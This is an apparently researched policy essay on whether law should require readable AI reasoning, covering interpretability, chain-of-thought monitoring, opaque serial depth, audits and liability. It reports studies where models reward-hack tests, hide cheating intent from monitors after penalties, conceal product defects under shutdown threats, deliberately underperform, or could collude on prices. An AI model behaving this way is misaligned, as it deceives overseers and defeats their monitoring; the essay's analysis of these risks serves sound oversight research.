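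Developers can reduce this overhead by letting agents exchange internal states. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Zou and colleagues had agents pass on their working memory as numbers. In mathematics, science and programming tests with small open models, the agents generated at least 70% less text and finished about four times as fast, and accuracy rose by up to 14.6%. Such a system is still modular, but people can't read what passes between the modules. A law that rewarded modular design without requiring readable messages would reward this system too.

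### Reading an ordinary network after training

Many developers would rather find better ways to interpret their models than change the design. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to break networks down into understandable components and explain fully how they work together. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now focused more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model had proved difficult to achieve, and monitoring had become more urgent, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

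Anthropic's method for turning a model's internal activity into text is one of the more promising tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The translations revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported the finding. An investigator would need similar confirmation, because the tool's training doesn't directly reward faithful translations.

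Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. UK AISI also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. A court or regulator that accepted these tools as a full substitute for readable reasoning would be trusting them more than Anthropic does.

Investigators don't yet use them routinely either. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack and found no mention of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the internals of the model mainly responsible. Henry accepts that this was partly because the tools for studying such long, complicated episodes are immature.

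Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from October 2026, gives more reason for optimism. It estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Only about 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Researchers had long believed that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, like the famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise.

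Some neurons look confusing only because researchers study what activates them instead of what they add to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe one that responds to both a password-cracking tool and the New Testament. It makes the word "John" more likely in both contexts, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the New Testament includes the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

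Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether written descriptions of neurons predict how they behave. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the studied model's specialised sections, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The model's predictions at each step therefore seem to depend mostly on a small share of its neurons.

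Even a small share of a model's neurons can be a very large number. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If 3% of those 286,000 had no explanation, more than 8,500 unexplained neurons would contribute to a single token. Even a perfect description of every neuron wouldn't explain how they combined to determine a dose.

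Readable neurons are more immediately useful for flagging problems. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that had received extra training.

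### Does a regulator need to understand the mechanism?

Konrad and colleagues think regulators shouldn't make understanding a model's internals the deciding condition for its use. They call this demand the open-box fallacy. Understanding isn't necessary when someone can check the output independently, as a proof checker can check a mathematical proof no matter what produced it. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons' brains work, relying on exams, supervision, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

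Understanding isn't enough either. Konrad and colleagues cite a medical study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internal activity and how well the model's output dealt with it. A regulator could also understand a device perfectly and still approve it without a plan for noticing faults later. In a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, the documents for only 62 included a forward-looking study of the device's performance after release.

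One proposal is to approve each use of a model separately, and only if it meets six conditions. The approval must cover a defined use, and someone must be able to check the outputs independently. The operator must monitor the system after release, and a named party must be responsible for it. People affected must be able to challenge decisions, and there must be a procedure for withdrawing the system. Readable reasoning would be neither necessary nor sufficient for approval. The proposal would therefore penalise uses whose outputs nobody can check independently, and developers would gain from readable reasoning only where it helped with that checking.

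One objection is that tests of behaviour miss rare failures. Suppose one in every 100,000 doses from a type of pump is dangerous. A trial of 10,000 doses has only about a 10% chance of including a dangerous one. If 50,000 patients then use the pump four times a day, they will receive about two dangerous doses a day in total. Monitoring after release would eventually reveal the problem, but only after it had harmed patients.

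Testing is even less reliable if a model can recognise a test. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test transcripts from transcripts of real use almost as well as people did. Henry argues that testing fails if a model behaves differently when watched, but that a tool that inspects the model's computations wouldn't obviously fail. Konrad and colleagues accept that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims. They would require it where no other evidence is reliable, but not for every use.

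Inspecting a model's internals has already revealed problems that ordinary tests could miss. Researchers studying the bracket-counting circuit predicted from its mechanism that it would fail on long lists. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A regulator who only asked such a model questions might conclude that it was safe. But the bracket circuit came from a tiny model, and no current tool can search a frontier model for every rare failure. Requiring a full explanation before approval would therefore amount to a ban, but regulators could require inspection for particular dangers using existing tools.

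Understanding also matters after an accident. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, compares language models with aircraft, whose flight recorders help engineers work out why a plane crashed. Schliesser sees no equivalent for language models and doubts that one is possible at a reasonable cost. Withdrawing a faulty pump protects patients even if nobody knows what went wrong, but to build a safer replacement, the manufacturer needs to know at least which part failed. If the pump is modular, engineers can learn this from its log without interpreting the network.

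## Would firms produce explanations for show?

Engineers can learn from a log or a chain of thought only if it is an accurate record, but a law that rewards readable records also gives firms a reason to make them look good. A firm can do this with paperwork or, deliberately or by accident, by training its model to write more respectable reasoning.

### Policies that satisfy a judge

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but gave them little guidance on how to comply. Many set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Some of these changed how firms hired and promoted people, but others changed very little. Compliance is symbolic when a firm adopts the visible forms a law asks for but carries on as before.

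In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that the courts made this worse. Judges couldn't easily see whether a firm discriminated, so they came to treat the policies they could see as evidence of fair treatment. In 1998, for example, the Supreme Court let employers defend some harassment cases by showing that they had taken reasonable care and that the victim had unreasonably failed to use their procedures. A written policy became the usual way to show that care, so employers had helped to decide what counted as obeying the law.

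The AI Act's duty to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent" is similarly vague, and a judge who can't interpret a neural network may rely on a report about it. AI also adds a problem that the employers Edelman studied didn't have, because training can change a model's reasoning to please a judge, whereas an anti-harassment policy can't change by itself.

### New York's audits of hiring software

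New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, shows what can happen when firms decide for themselves whether a disclosure duty applies. Employers that use automated tools to assess candidates must publish an independent bias audit every year and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

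For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and the required notices from 13. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if its output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrules a human conclusion. An employer can decide that its recruiters don't rely on the tool that heavily, and it doesn't have to tell anyone, so outsiders can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

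An employer whose audit goes badly has good reason to decide that it is exempt from the law. The law sets no pass mark, so the employer could publish the audit and keep using the tool, but the figures might embarrass it or help a rejected applicant sue. The fine for a first violation is at most $500. The city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

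In December 2025, the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers among the criticisms. The city had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Applicants were unlikely to report the problems the city missed, since they often didn't know that software had screened them. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

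Most of the employers in Wright's study published nothing, so the New York case is better evidence that firms will disclose nothing than that they will comply for show. A law on readable reasoning could have the same result if developers decided for themselves whether their models counted as opaque.

### Explanations that make a biased model look fair

Firms that explain their models can choose a flattering explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) called this "fairwashing" in a paper of that name and showed that a firm with an unfair black box can often find a simple set of rules that gives nearly the same decisions and looks much fairer. The firm could then present those rules as its reasons. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminated by race, yet two popular explanation tools attributed the models' decisions to harmless factors.

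These demonstrations by researchers show that a regulator can't rely on a post-hoc explanation when the firm chose both the model and the explanation method. They don't show how often firms produce misleading explanations. A firm would find it harder to cheat if the regulator tested the model on applicants who differ only in race, as long as the firm couldn't tell the test cases from real ones.

### When OpenAI penalised bad intentions

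In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that training can remove much of the advantage a chain of thought has over a post-hoc explanation. For *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that were graded by running a set of tests. The model learned to cheat, for example by making a program quit before the tests had run. It often wrote in its chain of thought that it was doing this, and a monitor built on another model, GPT-4o, could read it there.

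The researchers then added a penalty for reasoning in which the monitor saw an intention to cheat. This prevented some of the cheating, but most of it continued, and the monitor could no longer detect it because the model had learned to cheat without stating its intention. *Transparency & Regulating AI When It Can Deceive*, a commentary on the experiment, describes the model's new wording as vaguer and more innocuous.

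Training strengthens whatever raises the reward. Cheating still helped the model pass the tests, but the sentence announcing it now lowered the reward. The trick was so simple that the model could do it without writing that sentence, so leaving it out was an easy way to score higher.

The commentary warns that regulators who audit only explanations under the AI Act could end up assessing "staged compliance". It also argues that reading a model's internals is the only way to verify its behaviour. That claim is too strong, because the researchers could tell from the model's actions that it was still cheating. Regulators can do the same wherever they can check the work independently.

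### How a law could create the same pressure

Suppose a regulator fines a developer $1 million each time a model's chain of thought reveals cheating, and has no other way to detect it. The model cheats in 100 jobs, and its chain of thought reveals this in 90 of them. The developer can retrain the model to cheat half as often or to stop revealing the cheating there.

| Developer's choice | Cases of cheating | Cases admitted in the CoT | Fines |
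|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 90 | $90m |
| Halve the cheating | 50 | 45 | $45m |
| Train the model to keep quiet | 100 | 10 | $10m |

The developer saves the most money by training the model not to reveal its cheating in its chain of thought, and the regulator sees an apparent 89% drop in cheating. A court that raised damages because of an incriminating chain of thought would also encourage developers to do this.

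A company could end up producing explanations for show without anyone intending it. If it trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarming CoTs, it may pick the one that hides the most. Korbak and colleagues describe two less obvious ways this could happen. If the people who rate a model's answers can also see its reasoning, their reactions can influence later training even when the automatic grader sees only the answers. And if a developer uses the CoT to find and fix loopholes in its training tasks, the loopholes that don't appear in the CoT will remain.

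Reading about monitoring might even teach a model to hide its reasoning. Bakker and Anwar reproduced an experiment by Haskins and colleagues in which a customer-service model first learned from invented documents to conceal product defects. Further documents described a monitor that read the model's reasoning and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found signs of concealment. These documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and no reward depended on the CoT. The model still made its strategy harder to read and kept denying defects. News about a law against incriminating reasoning would also enter future models' training data, though only as a tiny part of it.

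Rewarding only the final output can also make a model's chain of thought (CoT) harder to monitor. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. In their CoTs, the models mostly discussed staying within the limit, while their answers could be three times too long. Across this and two other tasks, the models broke the instructions 87% of the time on average, and a monitor reading the CoT flagged only 18% of these cases.

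Something similar could happen if a developer rewarded its model for passing a regulator's checklist that captured the law's purpose badly. The model might write about that purpose but act to satisfy the checklist, which would be symbolic compliance by the model itself.

### Companies have graded the reasoning by accident

Developers can put pressure on the CoT even when they are trying not to. In a 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

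Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier mistakes of this kind. A separate error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't decided how important it was to avoid this.

Anthropic doesn't know how much the larger error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one reassuring test, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This suggests it probably wasn't hiding a code in its choice of words, though the test can't show what the model left out of its reasoning.

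A more worrying result in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* comes from tests of whether models would continue compromising a piece of research. When Mythos Preview did so, its reasoning didn't match its output in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. The same error had affected all three models, so it doesn't easily explain why Mythos Preview's mismatch rate was so much higher.

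Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, suspects that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into the CoT than OpenAI's do, and that training pressure is largely responsible. He thinks this pressure probably came mainly from training the answers to look good, rather than from the accidents. On this view, that training also affects the reasoning because Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between the two.

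OpenAI made the same kind of mistake, and found it with a system it built to scan training runs for graders with access to the CoT. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the samples. The model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during that part of training, and OpenAI concluded that the error probably did little damage.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but explains how a serious change could barely affect the score. Suppose the model had mentioned a desire for power in one of every 1,000 affected samples, and the grader had marked those samples down until the mentions stopped. The score would hardly have changed, even though researchers would have lost their best warning of a dangerous goal.

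### Could training make models more open?

Leaving the CoT alone may not be the best way to protect it. Korbak and colleagues think supervising a model's reasoning could plausibly make the model safer, and that a firm promise to preserve the CoT in its present form might rule out such supervision. In 2026, researchers found several ways to make reasoning more informative through training.

Yan and Hewitt addressed this by telling the model what it was being rewarded for. They asked another language model to describe what the reward favoured, based on examples of outputs and their rewards, and added the description to the training prompts. In the programming task, where the reward favoured code that failed some of the tests, a model then wrote "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The reward still favoured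 the wrong behaviour, but the monitor was much more likely to detect it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly found that changes to training could make a model's shortcuts more visible in its CoT.

Bakker and Anwar's method rewards reasoning that helps predict the output. It improved both the customer-service model and a programming model that had learned to cheat while evading a monitor.

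| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programming: tasks on which the model cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programming: cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Programming: other work that the monitor wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer service: defects that the model denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer service: denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement in programming, because the monitor caught only 3.9% of the model's cheating when the model was rewarded simply for writing more. The method also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models whose reasoning hadn't been deliberately damaged.

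These results are good evidence that training on the CoT doesn't always lead to concealment. OpenAI penalized text that revealed an intention to cheat, so the model could avoid the penalty by hiding that intention. Bakker and Anwar's reward favors keeping an incriminating sentence if it predicts the output. But the monitor still missed more than 60% of the programming model's remaining cheating, and Bakker and Anwar haven't shown that the gains would survive further training or a determined attempt to evade monitors.

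### A ban on grading the reasoning

The Frontier Model Forum already recommends that developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", all else being equal. A legislature could make this recommendation binding, and the two Redwood reviews suggest that compliance would be fairly easy to check.

For example, a company could inspect 100 random samples of the exact input to its reward code. If 8% of inputs include the reasoning, the chance of missing the problem is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding Anthropic's smaller error. An automatic test could cover far more samples by changing only the reasoning and checking whether the score changes. Redwood estimates that Anthropic could have set up a fairly reliable process in a couple of person-weeks.

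A total ban would also prohibit Bakker and Anwar's method, which rewards the chain of thought directly. A better rule would stop developers from rewarding a model for hiding misconduct or penalising it for revealing misconduct, but would allow training that makes the text more informative. Regulators would need to examine the reward to tell the two kinds of training apart. Neither rule would address the flawed output rewards in Yan and Hewitt's experiment, or concealment that a model learns from an earlier model's text.

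### Does the reasoning affect the answer?

Regulators could also test whether a CoT affects the model's output. Suppose an insulin pump's model writes that a meal contains 80 grams of carbohydrate and gives 8 units of insulin. A tester changes the text to 20 grams and lets the model continue. If it now gives 2 units, the written figure affected the dose. If it still gives 8, that part of the reasoning may be there for show.

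In a related test, Bakker and Anwar looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by at least ten percentage points. On hard science questions, 42% of an ordinary model's CoTs contained such a passage. On ethical judgements, only 15% of a smaller model's did. A low figure doesn't prove that the reasoning is fake, because many sentences may each contribute a little. A model can also use every step it writes and still omit its motive, as the hint experiments showed, so a high figure doesn't prove that the reasoning is complete.

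Any test becomes less useful once developers train models to pass it. Anthropic therefore avoids training directly against its main monitors and alignment audits, which it treats like an exam the model hasn't seen. A regulator could likewise keep some tests secret. The tests that Guan and colleagues published let outsiders check a developer's results, but a developer could train on them.

### Auditors who can see the raw logs

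Someone independent has to run these tests, and the results can depend heavily on who that is. In New York, two public bodies looked at the same 32 companies, and one found one problem while the other found at least 17. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will work like accounting firms. But companies usually choose and pay their accounting firms, which gives the firms a reason not to upset them. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and charging the developer for the audit.

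Auditors would need the raw CoT instead of a summary, along with the details of training. Redwood's reviewer couldn't put a tight limit on the damage from OpenAI's mistake, partly because the amount of reinforcement learning was commercially sensitive. Developers would also have to keep the logs. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report safety incidents without specifying what evidence they must keep. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so auditors may struggle even with full access.

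### Lower penalties for honest records

A safe harbour is a rule that spares people some or all of a penalty if they meet certain conditions. American aviation has one for pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation if they promptly report it to a system run by NASA. A safe harbour for AI could reduce the fine when a developer preserves and hands over a chain of thought that reveals misconduct.

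In the earlier example, suppose auditors now find a fifth of the cases that the CoT doesn't reveal, and the fine for those remains $1 million. Each hidden case then costs the developer $200,000 on average. With the fine for revealed cases cut to $100,000, the developer expects to pay $11 million if it changes nothing and $19 million if it trains the model to leave cheating out of its CoT. Halving the cheating would reduce the bill to $5.5 million, so it is now the cheapest choice. This works only if auditors find enough of the hidden cases. If they found just one in 20, each hidden case would cost $50,000 on average, and the developer would again save money by hiding cases.

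The same protection could cover mistakes in training. Anthropic and OpenAI both published theirs, and OpenAI had to build a detector to find its own. A company that expected a large fine for each mistake would have less reason to look for them.

The discount should apply only to fines, so that victims still receive full compensation, and only if the developer acts on what the records reveal. Without the second condition, a company could store millions of honest chains of thought that nobody reads, and a judge might accept the archive as proof of good conduct, just as the judges in Edelman's research accepted a written policy.

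## Should a rule target architecture, test results, disclosure or liability?

A discount for honest records can work only once a legislature has decided what to penalise. It could limit how much reasoning a model's architecture lets it do without writing it down, or require developers to prove through tests that their monitors can catch a model misbehaving. It could instead leave design and monitoring to developers and require them to publish what they know about both, or make them pay when a model with unreadable reasoning causes harm. A model could satisfy any one of these rules and still be penalised under another.

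### Limiting the design

A limit on architecture would apply before a model exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues of Google DeepMind suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs so that people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading its CoT. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 position paper who now works at OpenAI, would like leading developers to commit to never training a large recurrent model.

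To enforce such a rule, a regulator needs a numerical measure. Layer counts are open to dispute because engineers can disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of simple operations between one readable point and the next. Each operation can combine at most two numbers, so adding eight numbers takes seven additions. The depth is only three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding sixteen numbers has a depth of four.

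The paper's example is a network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and then sets negative results to zero, which takes two operations in a row. Each neuron in the second layer takes four: one to multiply its inputs by weights, two to add the results in pairs, and one to set negatives to zero. The output takes three, one to multiply and two to add. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

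The same method gives 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. This is an upper bound, since someone might find a shallower way to do the same computation. DeepMind has published a program that calculates a bound in seconds. Its figures are about 28% higher than those from careful hand calculations, which can take hours.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has developed its own version of the measure and gives a rough formula for an ordinary transformer:

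depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

L is the number of layers, D is how many numbers the model keeps for each token, and T is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 60 layers, 4,096 numbers per token (2^12) and a text of 131,072 tokens (2^17) has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. The table compares this model with some other designs.

| Design | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
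| 60 layers | 60 × 82 | 4,920 |
| 60 layers, text twice as long | 60 × 83 | 4,980 |
| 120 layers | 120 × 82 | 9,840 |
| 60 layers, looped twice | 2 × 4,920 | 9,840 |
| 60 layers, looped 32 times | 32 × 4,920 | 157,440 |
| 60 layers, 1,000 continuous thoughts | 1,000 × 4,920 | 4,920,000 |

Looping 60 layers twice gives the same depth as stacking 120, so a depth limit wouldn't ban looping itself. Among openly available models that write out their chain of thought, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000. A limit of 20,000 would therefore keep all of those models legal. It would let the 60-layer model loop four times but not five, and would rule out long chains of latent reasoning. Developers would also know that a design was illegal before paying to train it. Redwood proposes that companies report their models' depth, not that governments cap it.

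The calculation depends on which points count as readable. Redwood counts a model's text as readable if the model learned its vocabulary from material that people can understand and nobody has since changed the design to make the text carry another kind of data. Without the second condition, a company could meet the definition with a model that translates its internal state into a long block of text at every step and then translates the text back. If the translation were nearly perfect, the text would just be another way to store the numbers that make up the internal state. A statute would need a similar clause, and companies' lawyers would look for other ways around it.

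Redwood's definition is deliberately permissive. Text counts as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish, because a rule that applies before training can't depend on what the model writes afterwards. A company could also train its model to leave cheating out of its CoT, as in OpenAI's 2025 experiment, without increasing the depth. If agents share parts of their working memory as numbers, they may communicate secretly while the depth rises only slightly.

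The measure can also overstate a model's capacity for hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, has a high depth for its number of layers. Redwood attributes this to long chains of trivial operations and considers it a flaw in its own definition of depth. However, Redwood finds the change that raised the depth of another Chinese model, Kimi-K3, somewhat concerning. A limit on depth could also ban a model whose hidden states people had learned to interpret. Researchers at Google DeepMind report that they can often interpret those of DiffusionGemma, which has high opaque depth. Redwood doubts that such methods will fully replace a readable CoT.

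The most serious objection to a depth limit is that depth may not be the main reason models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI maintains that it isn't the main reason in Astra's case. Redwood thinks the public evidence is also consistent with greater depth being a significant cause, and it regards even a doubling of depth as equivalent to years of ordinary growth. If depth was a significant cause, a limit might have helped, but it would have had to be much lower than 20,000 for a company whose models started at 5,000.

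### Making the monitor pass a test

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, proposed a rule in 2026 that leaves the design to the developer. Labs would use a model internally only if it couldn't carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even when testers tried hard to elicit that ability. The monitor could read the model's chain of thought, inspect the network's internals or use any other method the lab relied on in practice. Hubinger would probably start with a joint statement from the labs, a call for legislation or a transparency requirement rather than a full ban.

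The proposal should be acceptable to both sides of the argument over latent reasoning. Anyone who believes that interpretability tools can replace a readable chain of thought can demonstrate this by passing the test. A lab that fails can improve its monitors or undo whatever made the model harder to monitor. The rule would also cover models that a lab never releases, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

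Other researchers replied that the test would come too late. A lab might have spent $2 billion training a model, only to find that its monitor catches 96 of 100 sabotage attempts when the agreement requires 99. The lab could train a new model, or it could argue that the testers pushed the model harder than real use would, that two of the four misses were harmless, and that a week of extra training has fixed the others. Its staff will have spent months on the model and will want to use it. The same dispute would arise over every new model, whereas a depth limit settles the matter at the design stage.

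The evidence might also arrive slowly. Suppose the length of the tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning doubles with each generation under an ordinary design and triples under a new one. If both start at four minutes, the first comparison shows no difference. Three generations later the figures are 32 and 108 minutes, and the lab may have invested too much in the new design to abandon it. Defenders of the test are probably right that a lab will give up a promising design more readily once it has clear evidence of harm, but this helps only if the evidence comes early enough.

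Tests also cover only the behaviour that testers think of. Nobody would have designed a test for agents that attack another company to find out how a scoring program works. Investigators learned about that motive because they could read the agents' chain of thought. A model could therefore pass every sabotage test and still be much harder to understand than its predecessor.

Whether a model passes can depend on which behaviour is tested. In OpenAI's tests, a specialised monitor almost always caught Astra when it sabotaged a copy of the company's systems, but a CoT monitor missed most of the answers that Astra deliberately got wrong. Astra might therefore pass a test that counted only destructive acts as sabotage, but fail one that also counted secret underperformance.

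A legislature could borrow UK AISI's definition of monitorability, which isn't legally binding, but it would still have to set a pass mark. A strict pass mark requires a lot of testing. If a monitor catches all 100 attempts in a test, it might still miss about 3% of attempts in the long run. Testers would need about 300 attempts without a miss to be 95% confident that the true miss rate was below 1%.

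More capable models are better at reasoning without writing out their steps, so the test would also limit capability. A lab could scale up its models only as fast as its monitors improved. One supporter of the proposal saw this as an advantage, because a ban on latent reasoning alone would not stop models from getting better at unwritten reasoning.

### Making developers publish what they know

A disclosure rule would let companies choose any design as long as they disclosed it. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models and have outsiders verify it. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes. Redwood wants prototypes included so that public research can keep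 up with new designs, and because a company can drop a bad design more cheaply at an early stage.

Companies would also share their evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the full results, run their own experiments and publish their findings with trade secrets removed. Each company would publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is safe, and how it plans to weigh performance against monitorability. Redwood would also like to know how much each company invests in these designs, for example as a rough share of its research computing.

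Besides depth, companies could report how much a new method improves a model's no-CoT capability compared with how much it improves overall capability. As an invented example, suppose that in past models, every 10 points of overall progress came with 6 points of progress without a CoT. If a new design brought 10 points overall and 15 without a CoT, outsiders would have reason to ask what had changed, even if the company kept the design secret. This comparison would be especially useful in the dispute over Astra.

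Davies and Bearman propose four indicators that they consider relevant and feasible to disclose. Two describe whether the CoT reads like natural language and whether it is faithful. The other two, detection and uplift, describe how well monitoring works. For instance, if a monitor catches 60% of misbehaviour from a model's actions alone and 85% when it can also read the CoT, the uplift is 25 percentage points. They found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported all four indicators. But each indicator had been reported by at least one frontier developer, so a company would find it hard to argue that any was impossible to measure.

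The obvious weakness of a disclosure rule is that a company can report that a model is harder to monitor and still release it. OpenAI described Astra's lower monitorability in detail and released the model anyway. The policy document Redwood proposes would at least require a company to state its trade-offs in advance. If the company included that policy in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the state could enforce it.

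Disclosure could also stop companies from abandoning readable reasoning because of a false rumour. After the reports about Astra's recurrent depth, rivals might have wrongly concluded that they needed neuralese to keep up. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". His assurance about Astra's depth might have settled the question if an independent body had already verified the figure. The policy writer Dean Ball took the episode as evidence that companies need legally required audits, much as investors rely on audited accounts instead of arguing about a company's finances online.

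### Making someone answer for the harm

Winter and Cullen O'Keefe instead consider what happens after an AI system has done something wrong. In a November 2026 article, they argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, opening with the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents.

AI agents create an unusual gap in accountability because, as LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains, the law places duties on persons, and an AI agent isn't one. An agent told to follow the law therefore has no legal duties of its own to follow. If it does something that would be a crime for a human employee, a court has to find a person or company that was careless, knew about the danger or gave the order.

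To decide liability, a court often needs to know why an AI agent acted. For example, two petrol stations might let AI agents set their prices, which soon rise to the same high level. American law generally lets competitors match each other's prices but not agree to fix them. If one agent's chain of thought contains "I will signal that we'll keep prices high if they do", investigators have a lead. But they see only two identical prices, which may be legal, if the agents reason in internal numbers. An opaque agent could therefore let its owner benefit from collusion with very little risk that anyone could prove it.

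Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in the liability rules for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models. The petrol stations' owners chose to use the agents but had no control over how the model reasoned. If developers shared liability whenever nobody could reconstruct an agent's reasons, part of the cost would fall on the company that could change the design.

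Liability has a practical advantage over the other approaches because it doesn't need a regulator to act first. Cen and colleagues call private lawsuits a critical way to curb AI risks, particularly where governments have done nothing. But lawsuits come after the harm, and readable records can be used against the developer that kept them. A court would also have to decide whether a system was too opaque, and judges aren't well placed to invent a measure of opacity.

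Rules on architecture or test results could support liability claims. If EU law made a depth limit or a monitoring test a mandatory safety requirement, victims could show a breach to trigger the product directive's presumption of a defect, provided the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. They wouldn't need to argue about the system's complexity. Companies that complied would find it easier to defend themselves, and the court wouldn't need to assess the network.

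### Checking a design without seeing it

Each rule requires an inspector to see something different, and gives the developer something different to hide.

| Rule | What an inspector needs | What a developer might hide |
|---|---|---|
| Depth limit | The design, or staff who know it | A deeper model in internal use |
| Monitoring test | The model and the monitor | Training aimed at the test |
| Disclosure | Full, unedited results | Experiments that went badly |
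| Liability | Logs from the time of the harm | Deleted or falsified records |

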